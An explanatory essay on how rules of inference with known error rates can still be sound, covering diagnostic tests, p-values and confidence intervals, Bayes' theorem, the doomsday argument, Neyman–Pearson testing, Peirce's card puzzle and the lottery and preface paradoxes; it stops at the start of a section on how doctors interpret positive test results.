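# Can a rule that is known to give wrong answers sometimes still be a sound basis for reasoning? Statistical tests, diagnostic tests and anthropic arguments

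## What does it mean for a rule of inference to be known to fail sometimes?

A rule of inference is a fixed procedure for getting from information, such as premises, measurements or a laboratory result, to a conclusion. Several of the most useful rules give wrong conclusions at a known rate, and their users accept this rather than abandon the rule after one error. A medical test misses some sick people and gives false alarms for some healthy ones. A statistical test will sometimes come out positive for a drug that does nothing.

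The same tolerance of error matters for the doomsday argument, which is much stranger. It is an attempt to estimate how long humanity will last from little more than one's own position in human history. It is the best-known example of *anthropic reasoning*, which means reasoning from the fact that one exists, or from one's position among observers. An obvious objection is that somebody in the Stone Age could have used the argument and got a badly wrong answer. Its defenders reply that every statistical method gives some of its users wrong answers. To judge that reply, we need some vocabulary for describing what an error rate is and what it is a rate of.

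### Rules that a single failure refutes, and rules that it doesn't

Either the butler or the gardener did it, and the butler didn't, so the gardener did. If both premises of this argument are true, so is the conclusion, and logicians call an argument with this property valid. *The scope of logic*, the Open Logic Project textbook chapter from which the example comes, defines a valid argument as one with no counterexamples, where a counterexample is a case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion isn't. A single counterexample makes an argument invalid, even if the case is only imagined. If the premises are in fact true and the conclusion is in fact false, the actual world is the counterexample. A rule that led from truths to a falsehood even once in a million uses would therefore be deductively invalid.

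Very little of what people believe about the world rests on arguments like that. The same chapter discusses the argument that it will snow in Calgary this winter because it has snowed there every winter so far. It treats this as an argument that can be good but is still invalid, because a winter without snow remains possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* (2005) calls an argument inductively valid when its premises make the conclusion more likely or more reasonable without guaranteeing it. In its example, someone who has seen only white swans may expect a swan named Smoothy to be white, but Smoothy may turn out to be black. Philosophers also call such inferences *ampliative* because, as another entry in the encyclopedia explains, the conclusion goes beyond what the premises logically contain. Anyone who wants to learn about a population from a sample, or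 about the future from the past, needs rules like this and has to accept that they sometimes give wrong answers.

If Smoothy is black, the belief about Smoothy was false. The policy of expecting the next swan to resemble the earlier ones may still be a good one, because nobody who understood it expected it to work every time. Ampliative rules can still be criticized, though. Suppose a manufacturer sells a test as wrong in 5% of uses, and it is wrong in 40 of the first 100. The manufacturer's claim is then almost certainly false, although none of the 40 errors would have refuted it alone. The evidence against a fallible rule comes from comparing how often it fails with the error rate claimed for it. Arguably, a rule must also meet a minimum standard of accuracy. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, two critics whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom answers in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday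 Argument* (2002), hold that a good inductive method must at least guide people to the truth better than a coin toss.

### Counting the errors of a diagnostic test

A tally needs a denominator. The *error rate* of a rule is the proportion of its uses, in a stated collection of uses, in which its answer is wrong, and the choice of collection matters more than one might expect. Imagine a clinic that tests 1,000 people for some condition, which 100 of them have:

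| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the condition | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Without the condition | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Everyone | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The test gives the wrong result for 55 people (10 missed cases and 45 false alarms), so its error rate in this group is 5.5%. Its *sensitivity*, the proportion of people with the condition who test positive, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its *specificity*, the proportion of people without the condition who test negative, is 855 out of 900, or 95%. The *false-positive rate* is the remaining 5%, the 45 out of 900 people without the condition who test positive. The *base rate*, how common the condition is in the group before anyone sees a result, is 10%.

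The clinic has handed out 135 positive results, of which 90 are correct and 45 are false alarms. The *positive predictive value*, the proportion of positive results that are correct, is therefore about 67%, and the remaining third are wrong. That third is an example of a *conditional error rate*, the error rate among only those uses that share some known feature of the case at hand, here a positive result. The same test is therefore wrong for 5.5% of everyone tested, 5% of healthy people, and 33% of people who test positive. All three figures are correct, but a person who hears only "95% accurate" can't tell which of them the speaker had in mind.

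### Statistical tests and confidence intervals

Statisticians can often calculate a rule's error rate before they collect any data. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014), the hypotheses in statistical methods are probability distributions over possible data sets. Such a hypothesis specifies how often each possible result would occur if the hypothesis were true, which is enough to calculate how often a given rule would go wrong.

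Suppose somebody tosses a coin ten times to test whether it is fair and gets nine heads. The hypothesis being tested, called the *null hypothesis*, is that heads and tails are equally likely. A null hypothesis usually amounts to "nothing is going on". The *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the rest of the model were true. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), published for the American Statistical Association, gives essentially this definition. Results at least as lopsided as nine heads are nine or ten heads and nine or ten tails. They account for 22 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences, so the p-value is about 0.021. This is not the probability that the coin is fair.

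The *significance level* is a threshold for the p-value, fixed in advance, at or below which the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. With the customary level of 0.05, nine heads out of ten lead to rejection and eight heads (a p-value of about 0.109) do not. A fair coin will fail this test in 22 runs out of 1,024, or 2.1% of the time. This is the false-positive rate, which for statistical tests means the proportion of true null hypotheses that the test rejects. The significance level is an upper limit on that rate. The two numbers differ here only because ten tosses have so few possible outcomes, and with finer-grained data they are nearly equal.

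The choice of 0.05 is a convention. Wasserstein and Lazar recount a point the statistician George Cobb made on a discussion forum, that colleges teach the number because journals and scientists use it, and scientists use it because they learned it in college.

Where a test gives a yes or a no, a *confidence interval* gives a range of values for an unknown quantity. A rule computes the range from the data, and the rule's *coverage* is the proportion of uses in which the range contains the true value. Suppose a kitchen scale reads within 2 grams of the true weight in 95% of weighings. A cook who always takes the reading and allows 2 grams either way is using a rule with 95% coverage, and when the scale reads 500 grams, the 95% confidence interval is 498 to 502 grams. Coverage is a property of the rule over many weighings. The particular bag of flour on the scale has a fixed weight, which the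 interval either contains or doesn't.

People who use these definitions professionally often misread them, even though they are easy to state. Greenland, Senn and five co-authors listed 25 misinterpretations of p-values, confidence intervals and statistical power (a test's probability of detecting a real effect).

### Bayes' theorem

Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result given the condition. A patient with a positive result wants the reverse, the probability of the condition given the result. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

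P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the upright bar means "given". P(H), the *prior*, is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and P(H | E), the *posterior*, is its probability afterwards. P(E | H), the *likelihood*, is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence whether or not H is true, makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

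For the clinic, the prior is the base rate, 0.10, and the likelihood is the sensitivity, 0.90, so their product is 0.09. Positive results also come from people without the condition, with probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. P(E) is therefore 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135. Dividing 0.09 by 0.135 gives two thirds, the same 67% found by counting people in the table.

When we compare two hypotheses, P(E) cancels out of Bayes' theorem, and the ratio of the posteriors equals the ratio of the priors times the ratio of the likelihoods. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott illustrates this in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) with an example adapted from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Somebody picks an urn at random, draws a ball from it at random, and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that number was 1/10 with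 the small urn and 1/1,000 with the large one. The odds were even at the start, so they are now 100 to 1 in favour of the small urn.

### Anthropic reasoning and the two doomsday arguments

In anthropic reasoning, the reasoner takes the place of the ball in the urn case, but nobody actually makes a draw. Bostrom's *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption* (2002) begins with a simple example. The world consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells and one prisoner in each. The prisoners all know that ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, but none can see the colour of their own. Most people say that a prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, and they say this without asking how the prisoners came to be in their cells.

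That answer relies on the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), the principle that one should reason as if one were a random draw from all the actual observers in one's *reference class*. The reference class is the group of observers one counts oneself among. SSA does not assume that such a draw took place. Bostrom (2001), in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument*, insists that SSA concerns how confident a rational person should be, not the objective chance of having been born in one place or another. There is no settled answer to how broad the reference class should be, for example whether it should include all humans or all intelligent beings. Bostrom acknowledges this in his *FAQ* on the doomsday argument.

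*Gott's rule* comes from Gott's visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. He recounts in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that he had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but also no reason to think he was visiting at a special moment in the Wall's existence. He therefore gave himself a 95% chance, to use the figure he later settled on, of being there during the middle 95% of its lifetime. At the start of this middle stretch, 2.5% (1/40) of the lifetime has passed and 39/40 remains, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At its end, these fractions are reversed, so the future is 1/39 as long as the past. The rule is that, with 95% confidence, a thing's future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its present age. For any confidence level c, the same reasoning gives a factor of (1 + c)/(1 − c), which is 39 for 95% and 3 for 50%. Gott used the 50%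 version at the Wall. He told a friend that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993) and applied it to humanity. For a species about 200,000 years old, it gives between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. In *The Doomsday Argument* (2002), Bostrom considers it necessary to count births instead of years because the population has grown so much. He estimates that about 60 billion people had been born, which gives a range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion further births. If the population stays large, that could mean a much earlier end. Gott recognises exceptions. He would not use the rule at a wedding to forecast how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come specifically to see it begin.

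The *Carter–Leslie argument* puts the thought into Bayesian form. The physicist Brandon Carter, by Bostrom's account, had the idea first but did not publish it. Leslie gave the first clear statement in print in 1989. The argument treats a person's *birth rank*, their place in the order of all human births, like the number on the ball. Leslie's guiding idea is that people who have no reason to believe otherwise should take their place in human history to be fairly ordinary. SSA makes this precise. Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001) places SSA at the step that sets the probability of having a particular birth rank, if N humans ever live, to 1/N. If one possible total is a thousand times smaller than another, and a person's rank fits within both, that rank is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total, and Bayes' theorem shifts the odds towards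 that total by the same factor. Someone who began with excellent reasons to expect a long future may still expect one, but with less confidence. Gott's rule takes no account of such reasons, and Bostrom rejects it mainly on that ground.

The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) is the rule that one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Adding it undoes the whole inference. Crisford explains why in *What does a 1950s maths problem mean for the future of humanity?* SIA multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by its number of observers, and SSA divides by that same number when one learns one's birth rank, so the probabilities end up where they started. Crisford thinks SIA's biggest problem is its lack of a philosophical justification.

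### Three questions to ask of a rule that sometimes fails

An early human who used either doomsday argument would have been misled. Bostrom's *FAQ* grants this but replies that the earliest humans were in a highly untypical position, where probabilistic reasoning fails, and that the people it misled were a minority who "were just unlucky". Bostrom wrote those answers in the role of a believer. He thinks the argument is inconclusive, but he defends it here because he considers this objection a bad one. *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* adds that if all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans ever to live, 90% of them will be right.

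The 90% figure is certainly correct because it follows from the meaning of "first tenth" alone. Nine tenths of any finite queue stand outside its first tenth, whatever the queue is for and however long it turns out to be. The clinic, by contrast, knows its error rates from counting patients whose true condition doctors established in some other way, and the coin-tosser's rate follows from a model of the coin. The doomsday argument's error rate is therefore known more securely than those of most medical tests. What a person may conclude from the argument is less clear, because "is this a good rule?" combines three questions with different answers.

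If every prisoner in the dungeon guesses "blue", 90 out of 100 guesses are correct. The rule's success rate is a fact about all the guesses together, and we can know it without knowing anything about any particular prisoner.

A prisoner, however, makes only one guess and wants to know how likely *that* answer is to be right. Without any other information, 90% seems the natural figure again. But suppose there are flecks of red paint on the floor of eight of the red cells and two of the blue ones, and that a prisoner who knows this finds flecks. Ten prisoners are in that position, and "blue" is wrong for eight of them. The rule's overall error rate is still 10%, but its conditional error rate for a prisoner who has seen flecks is 80%, and that is the figure the prisoner should care about. Much of the dispute over the doomsday argument is about whether anything people know about their own place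 in history changes the error rate as the flecks do.

Judging a fallible rule also requires asking whether a better one is available. Bostrom says that pointing to the people a method misleads does not settle whether it is the best way of arriving at the truth. Pointing to the people who are right does not settle it either. In his dungeon example, he notes, a list giving the correct colour for each prisoner by name would be right for all 100 prisoners, while "blue" is right for 90. But no prisoner can tell the correct list from the countless incorrect ones, and anybody who followed it would merely have been lucky. Rules that people can choose may have equal error rates but differ greatly in usefulness. Gott gives three forecasts, each at 95% confidence, of how much longer Bill Clinton would be president as of May 1993. Gott's rule, using only Clinton's 127 days in office, gives 3 to 4,953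 days. The terms of earlier presidents narrow this to between 72 and 4,295 days, and the constitutional limits together with the historical rates of death, resignation and re-election narrow it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the forecast date, inside all three ranges, so a tally of hits and misses would have scored the three methods equally.

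## What does a known error rate guarantee over many uses?

One can defend a rule that sometimes fails by pointing out how often it succeeds. In 1878 the American philosopher and scientist Charles Sanders Peirce built a theory of probable reasoning on this idea. He held that every argument belongs to a family of arguments built in the same way. A deductive argument is good because every member of its family with true premises has a true conclusion, and a probable argument is good because most of them do. The probability of an argument is the proportion of those members that have true conclusions. One of his examples is that 99 Cretans in 100 are liars and Epimenides is a Cretan, so Epimenides is a liar. Somebody who always reasons like this will be right 99 times in 100. But Epimenides himself either is a liar or isn't, and Peirce thought the 99% figure described nothing about him alone.

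Inferences from a sample are harder because they go from a few known Cretans to Cretans in general. Peirce denied that anyone could calculate the probability of such a conclusion, since we would have to know how often nature produces populations of each kind. But we can calculate how often the procedure comes close to the truth. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are white. Somebody who doesn't know this draws four balls, putting each one back, and uses the proportion of white balls drawn as an estimate. The estimate will be a quarter in 32 cases out of 81 and a half in 24, so it will be within a sixth of the truth about 69% of the time. Larger samples do better. By a formula Peirce gives, an estimate from 1,000 draws will be within 2.6 percentage points of the truth at least about nine times in ten, whatever the true proportion is.

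Thirty years later, in *A Neglected Argument* (1908), Peirce made a different promise, that induction "may lead us into error" but follows a method that reduces the error if we persist with it. Someone who keeps drawing from the same urn gets closer to its true proportion, but a clinic whose test has a 5% error rate keeps making errors at that rate however many new patients it tests. Statistical and medical tests usually come with the clinic's kind of guarantee, an error rate that stays the same over many uses.

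### Rules of behaviour

The modern form of this guarantee comes from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Their *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) begins with a disagreement between two French mathematicians, Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel, about testing whether stars that look close together in the sky form a real group. The usual method was to calculate how improbable such a grouping would be by chance. Bertrand thought that no test of this kind could be reliable, while Borel thought that one could be if astronomers chose a suitable feature of the stars to test.

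Neyman and Pearson thought that Bertrand and Borel were answering different questions. They agreed with Bertrand that improbability alone can't be evidence that these particular stars form a group, because any exact value of a continuous quantity, such as the angle between two stars, has a probability of zero. But they thought Borel was right if we instead want a rule for accepting and rejecting hypotheses such that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". We would calculate a number from the data, reject the hypothesis if the number is above a fixed limit, and accept it otherwise. Neyman and Pearson were explicit that we would learn nothing from following such a rule about whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case.

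Neyman later called this *inductive behaviour*, in contrast to inductive reasoning. In *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (1957) he illustrated it with an example from a textbook by his rival R. A. Fisher. Fisher had tested whether several ways of crossing mice all produced the same proportions of coat colours, got a p-value below 0.01, and concluded that the differences were not due to chance. Neyman pointed out that this doesn't follow, because even if the proportions had been the same, a p-value that low would have turned up about once in a hundred experiments. According to Neyman, Fisher had taken a "calculated risk" by deciding to treat the differences as real from then on, which Neyman considered an act of will.

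On this view, a person can accept a hypothesis without believing it and believe something without acting on it. When Neyman took a pleasure trip by plane, he was convinced it would not end in an accident, but he bought insurance anyway because of the harm an accident would do. He likewise wanted researchers to choose stricter significance levels where a false rejection would do more harm.

This guarantee is easy to defend because it ensures only a low frequency of errors, and a person who only wants to act well on average needs no more than that. But I doubt many scientists would settle for it. Somebody who tests whether the universe is expanding presumably wants to know whether it is. Neyman, who worked on this problem himself, described even his own group's conclusions as decisions about which model to try next. But Pearson seems to have wanted more than a low frequency of errors. The philosopher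 Deborah Mayo (1992) argues that he did not share the purely behavioural view, and that the theory grew out of an interest in what causes experimental results, including whether an effect is real or spurious.

Gelman and Robert (2018), in *Not only defended but also applied*, classify the doomsday argument as an ordinary confidence interval that people have mistaken for a Bayesian inference. In their view, its 95% figure is an average over everyone in the group and may not apply to a particular case, especially when we know something else about that case.

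### Fifty errors in a thousand uses

Suppose people use a rule 1,000 times, with a 5% chance of error each time. Suppose also that the uses are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. The standard deviation, which measures how far the actual number typically is from the expected one, is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7. About 95% of such sets of 1,000 uses will contain between 37 and 63 errors.

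With 100,000 uses, the expected number of errors is 5,000 and the standard deviation is about 69. The count varies more than before, but as a proportion of the uses the standard deviation has shrunk from 0.7 percentage points to 0.07. With only ten uses, there is a 60% chance of no errors. An error rate is therefore a much better guide to the proportion of errors in a long run than in a short one, although large departures from it are still possible in a long run, just very improbable.

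The uses don't have to be of the same kind. In *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977), Neyman complained that he often heard scientists say a significance level only has meaning for somebody who tests the same hypothesis repeatedly. He imagined all of human experience as one long sequence of tests on subjects including astronomy, highway traffic and the weather. The proportion of true hypotheses that people wrongly reject will be close to the average of the levels they used. For example, if researchers test 400 true null hypotheses at the 1% level, 400 at the 5% level and 200 at the 10% level, we should expect 4 + 20 + 20 = 44 false positives, with a standard deviation of about 6.

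Independence matters much more. A laboratory might get all its test kits from one factory, with a 5% chance that the factory has calibrated its machine wrongly. If it has, every result is wrong, and otherwise every result is right. Each result still has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the expected number of errors in 1,000 uses is still 50, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000. If the kits come instead from ten factories, each supplying 100 kits and each with its own 5% chance of a bad calibration, the number of errors will be a multiple of 100.

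| How 1,000 uses share their errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 50 | 7 | practically zero |
| Ten batches of 100 | 50 | 69 | 60% |
| One shared source | 50 | 218 | 95% |

A user with a single supplier could therefore see a thousand correct results and learn only that one calibration had gone well. Predictions about the same thing often share their errors in this way. Everyone alive today who applies Gott's rule to the age of the human species will get nearly the same range, so they will all be right or all be wrong.

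### What the guarantee depends on

Researchers usually calculate an error rate from a model, so the calculation is only as reliable as the model. Neyman considered scientific theories to be models that are often inadequate, though an inadequate model may still be useful for limited purposes. He described a case from his own work in which a model failed. An American experiment called Whitetop tested whether seeding clouds from aircraft increases rainfall. Researchers randomly chose which suitable days to seed. Over five years, rainfall was significantly lower on the seeded days, by about 20%, across an area larger than the United Kingdom.

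Neyman at first believed the result and looked for an explanation in the atmosphere. His group then found that less rain had also fallen on the seeded days in the ten hours before seeding began, in places 90 to 180 miles away and partly upwind. Seeding can't affect earlier rain, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance, so something had gone wrong with the randomization. Neyman wondered whether the crews had stayed on the ground on some stormy days when they were supposed to seed, which would have left the seeded group with the drier weather. The significance test had assumed that chance alone decided which days were seeded. Because that assumption was false, the small p-value did not show that seeding had any effect.

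People relying on an error rate also need to use the rule in circumstances like those the rate describes. If the maker of the kitchen scale found its 95% coverage by weighing bags of flour in a warm room, nothing guarantees the same coverage for a cook who uses it in a cold store. Sometimes nobody has a real series of cases. In Neyman's definition, a probability of one half means that something happens in half of a specified *hypothetical* series of cases. We can calculate an error rate for a hypothetical series, but we can use the result to predict the errors people will make only if their actual uses behave like that series.

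Selective reporting breaks the guarantee even if the model is right. Suppose a researcher measures five independent outcomes of a treatment that does nothing, tests each at the 5% level, and reports only the strongest result. The chance that at least one of the five is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so the false-positive rate is more than four times the 5% that readers would assume. Borel had already insisted that researchers choose their test before they look at the results, and Neyman says this was one of the remarks that inspired him and Pearson. If journals publish only rejections, the 5% rate also doesn't describe the published results, because it applies to all the true null hypotheses that researchers tested, including those whose results were never published.

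The guarantee holds whatever the base rate is. A confidence interval may miss the true value in 5% of uses, whatever that value is. Some true values may be more common than others, but any mixture of groups that each have a 5% error rate also has a 5% error rate. The clinic's test misses 10% of people with the condition and gives false alarms for 5% of people without it, so its overall error rate is between 5% and 10%, however common the condition is. However, the share of positive results that are false does depend on the base rate, as does the share of significant findings that are false.

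Much of the method's appeal is that its error rate holds for every possible true value, so it can be used without a prior. Neyman gives the example of a government that surveys a random sample of a country's farms to estimate some average for all of them. Chance decides which farms are in the sample, but the average itself is a fixed number that wasn't drawn at random. He contrasts this with a clinic that measures the blood sugar of thousands of patients, where the true levels do have a distribution. The clinic could improve each estimate by using that distribution as a prior, but it has only imperfect measurements of the levels, and working back from these to the distribution is a problem in itself.

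### A 95% interval that says nothing

Anyone could produce a 95% confidence interval for any quantity by rolling a twenty-sided die. The interval is empty on a roll of 1 and is the whole number line on any other roll. The true value is on the number line, so the interval contains it 19 times out of 20.

This rule has 95% coverage whether it is used to estimate the weight of a bag of flour or the number of humans who will ever live, and it assumes only that the die is fair. It is still useless, because it always answers with either the whole number line or the empty interval. The first is certainly right and the second is certainly wrong, so nobody who has seen the roll would apply the 95% to the answer it gave.

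The same trick works for hypothesis tests. A researcher who ignores the data and rejects the null hypothesis whenever the die shows 1 has a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. Neyman and Pearson remarked that it is "very easy" to control this kind of error, since one can make the rate as low as one likes by rejecting less often. Their method therefore also requires the researcher to look for the test with the greatest power among those with an acceptable false-positive rate, meaning the one that most often rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. The die test has a power of only 5%. Neyman mentions experimental designs with a significance level of 1% and only a 2% chance of detecting even a large effect, and he says bluntly that they are not worth carrying out.

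Intervals should likewise usually exclude *wrong* values. The cook's interval of 2 grams either way will hardly ever include a weight that is 10 grams from the true weight, assuming the scale has no wild errors. The die's interval includes every wrong weight 95% of the time.

I think this affects how much weight to put on the claim that 90% of humans would be right to guess that they are not in the first tenth. That figure is beyond dispute, but so is the die's 95%, which shows that a rule can have a secure error rate and no value. Gott's rule is better than the die because it gives a finite range that depends on something observed. Its merit has to come from that range, and the error rate alone can't show how much merit it has.

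### Why the long run should matter to someone who chooses once

In 1878 Peirce described a puzzle that remains even when a good rule has a reliable error rate. A man must draw one card from one of two packs, and he will never face a choice like this again. The first pack contains 25 red cards and one black card, and the second contains 25 black cards and one red card. A red card will bring him eternal happiness, and a black one eternal misery. He should choose the first pack, and Peirce agreed that it would be foolish to deny it.

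But it's hard to say why, if probability is only a matter of how often a kind of inference succeeds. A long series of draws from the mostly red pack would bring up red 25 times in 26, but the man isn't going to make a long series. If he chooses that pack and gets the black card, it will be no comfort to him that most people in his position would have done well.

Neyman's sequence of varied problems helps in ordinary cases, because someone who takes a particular 5% risk only once will take many other risks in their life, and the errors will average out over all of them. In Peirce's example, everything depends on one card, so there are no other risks to average over. Peirce also argued that a lifetime of risks has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it is finite and its average is never certain. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss will probably win at first, but if he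 plays long enough, he will have a losing streak that takes all his money. He thought insurance companies were in the same position.

Peirce argued that to reason logically, we must extend our interests beyond our own fate to a community with no definite limits, which includes every being we could ever come into intellectual contact with. The man with the cards should choose the mostly red pack because that policy is best for everyone who ever has to make such a choice. Peirce compared him to a soldier who knows that he will probably be shot as he climbs a wall, but also knows that the fort will fall if the whole regiment rushes forward. The man doesn't need to be this heroic himself, as long as he recognises that such an attitude is possible and judges his reasoning as someone who had it would.

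Peirce still held his view of the single case in *Lowell Lecture VI* (1903), where he imagined a lady who is afraid to board a steamer. He thought it a good argument to tell her that passengers come to serious harm on only one passage in thousands. But he thought it "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the theory of probability shows what is wise in an individual case.

Cheng notes in *Peirce's Puzzle and Logical Sentiment* that W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam both commented on the puzzle and on Peirce's answer. Putnam, in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*, finds the answer unbelievable. He would take the better pack mainly to avoid his own eternal misery, and the good of humanity would have very little to do with it. He also thinks the puzzle refutes the view that the only reason to be reasonable is that it leads to more success in the long run. On that view, people would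 have less reason to be reasonable as they neared the end of their lives, because they would have fewer bets left to make.

Putnam asked why we should expect what is probable, so pointing out that red is more probable on this one draw doesn't answer him. He concludes that we have a basic obligation to follow the probabilities even in a case that can't be repeated. He says his "spade is turned" here, a phrase from Ludwig Wittgenstein, meaning that he can't derive the obligation from anything else.

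Another possible answer is that the pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and this seems to be what the man is relying on. It is a fact about this draw and not about any long series, though it explains why a long series would go well. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) argue somewhat similarly that error probabilities matter in statistical tests because they help to show whether a hypothesis has passed a severe test, roughly one that it would probably have failed if it were false. If a drug passes such a test, that one result is evidence about the drug, even if nobody ever runs the test again. The die test is not severe, since a false hypothesis would pass it 95% of the time.

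I find this more convincing than Peirce's appeal to the community, although it doesn't resolve Putnam's difficulty. We can still ask why a larger number of red cards is a reason to expect a red one, and there may be no further answer. Putnam adds that we should follow the probabilities in an individual case *unless* we know of some way in which the case is atypical, as a prisoner in the dungeon does after finding flecks of red paint.

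The choice between these answers matters for the doomsday argument. Its defenders appeal to the whole community of people who might use it, most of whom would be right, which is very close to Peirce's own justification. If the justification comes from the pack instead, the argument is harder to defend, because nobody drew us from anything. But Peirce's version would be an odd one for them to adopt. He admitted that there was no reason to think the human race would last forever, and he rested the logic of probability partly on the *hope* that the community of reasoners would continue beyond any date we could name. If the doomsday argument is right, a very long future is less likely than we thought, for humans at least.

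### Believing every answer while knowing that some are wrong

Suppose a researcher runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and all 20 null hypotheses are true. The chance that every test gives the right answer is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So although each test has only a 5% chance of being wrong, there is about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Anyone who uses fallible rules often enough ends up in this position, which raises the question of whether a person can reasonably accept each answer while believing that some of them are false.

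The philosopher Henry Kyburg made the problem precise with the *lottery paradox*, which he first presented in 1959. *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) quotes his version, which has a million tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If a high probability is ever enough for accepting a statement, we should accept that ticket 1 will lose, and likewise for every other ticket. It is also natural to think that if we may accept two statements separately, we may accept them together. But together, the million statements imply that no ticket will win, and we know that one will.

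David Makinson found a similar problem without any numbers. In 1964, as a graduate student, he was reading a textbook on the foundations of mathematics whose author acknowledged in the preface that some errors must surely remain. The author presumably believed every statement in the book and also that at least one was false. These beliefs can't all be true, but in his *preface paradox*, published in 1965, Makinson argued that the author was still rational. To see why, suppose a book makes 500 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true. The chance that it contains no errors is less than 1%.

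Kyburg's own solution was to give up the principle that we may always combine the statements we accept. He called the insistence on it "conjunctivitis". But much ordinary reasoning combines premises, so we can't simply do without the principle. Makinson suggests keeping it as a "lossy" rule, which loses some reliability at each step, but by an amount we can calculate. The chance that a combined statement is false is never more than the sum of the chances that its parts are false. Combining two statements that each have a 1% chance of error gives at most a 2% chance of error, which may be acceptable. For the researcher's 20 answers, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

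A Bayesian might prefer to assign each statement a probability instead of accepting it. Somebody who is 99.9999% sure that each ticket will lose, and certain that one will win, has no contradiction to explain. This seems to me the cleanest answer for lotteries, where the number of tickets fixes the probabilities. It is less helpful to someone who wanted to rely on error rates. The researcher can't work out how probable her hypotheses are from the 5% level alone. She would also need prior probabilities, and the error-rate guarantee was attractive largely because it didn't require them.

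The remaining option, demanding a higher probability before accepting anything, can't solve the paradox in general. If the threshold is 99.9999%, a lottery with ten million tickets brings the problem back, and there is a large enough lottery for any threshold short of certainty. Some philosophers therefore say that we should believe only what is certain. Kyburg replied that this would leave us with almost no beliefs about the world.

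A stricter threshold works if we know in advance how many answers we will combine. If the researcher uses a level of 0.25% for each of her 20 tests, the chance of even one false positive falls from 64% to about 5%. But her tests will then have less power, so they will miss more real effects unless she collects more data.

Douven writes in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief* that philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about how to resolve the lottery paradox. Neyman's purposes may not need a resolution, because accepting a statement in his sense means deciding how to act, and we can make one decision about each answer and another about all of them together. For example, the textbook's author can print every statement as it stands and also ask readers to send in corrections.

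## How likely is a positive diagnostic test to be wrong?

At the clinic in the earlier example, where 10% of people had the condition, a third of the positive results were wrong. That share changes with the base rate. The same test could be wrong in about five out of six positives at a clinic where the condition is rarer, and in fewer than one in five where it is more common.

### The same test in two groups of people

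Let b be the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. A person picked at random from the group has the condition and tests positive with probability s × b. The probability that the person doesn't have it but tests positive anyway is f × (1 − b). Every positive result comes about in one of these two ways, so their sum is the P(E) of Bayes' theorem, and

positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

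The clinic's test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so f is 5%. If 1% of people have the condition, the formula gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15%. If 20% have it, the formula gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%. The reason is easier to see if we count 10,000 people in each group:

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 2,000 |
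| True positives | 90 | 1,800 |
| People without the condition | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| False positives | 495 | 400 |
| All positive results | 585 | 2,200 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 82% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |

In the first group, healthy people outnumber sick people by 99 to 1, so 5% of the healthy people is far more people than 90% of the sick. In the second group, the ratio is only 4 to 1.

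The overall error rate doesn't show how trustworthy a positive result is. The test makes 505 errors in the first group and 600 in the second, counting both missed cases and false alarms, but its positive results are more trustworthy in the second. At a 1% base rate, a doctor could make fewer errors than the test by telling everybody that they are healthy. This would be wrong for only 100 people in 10,000, but it would miss every case.

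How much a positive result changes the odds of having the condition depends only on the ratio of s to f, called the *positive likelihood ratio*. Here it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and odds of 1 to 4 become 18 to 4. A positive result from this test is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above 1 in 19, or about 5%.

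### How doctors answer the question

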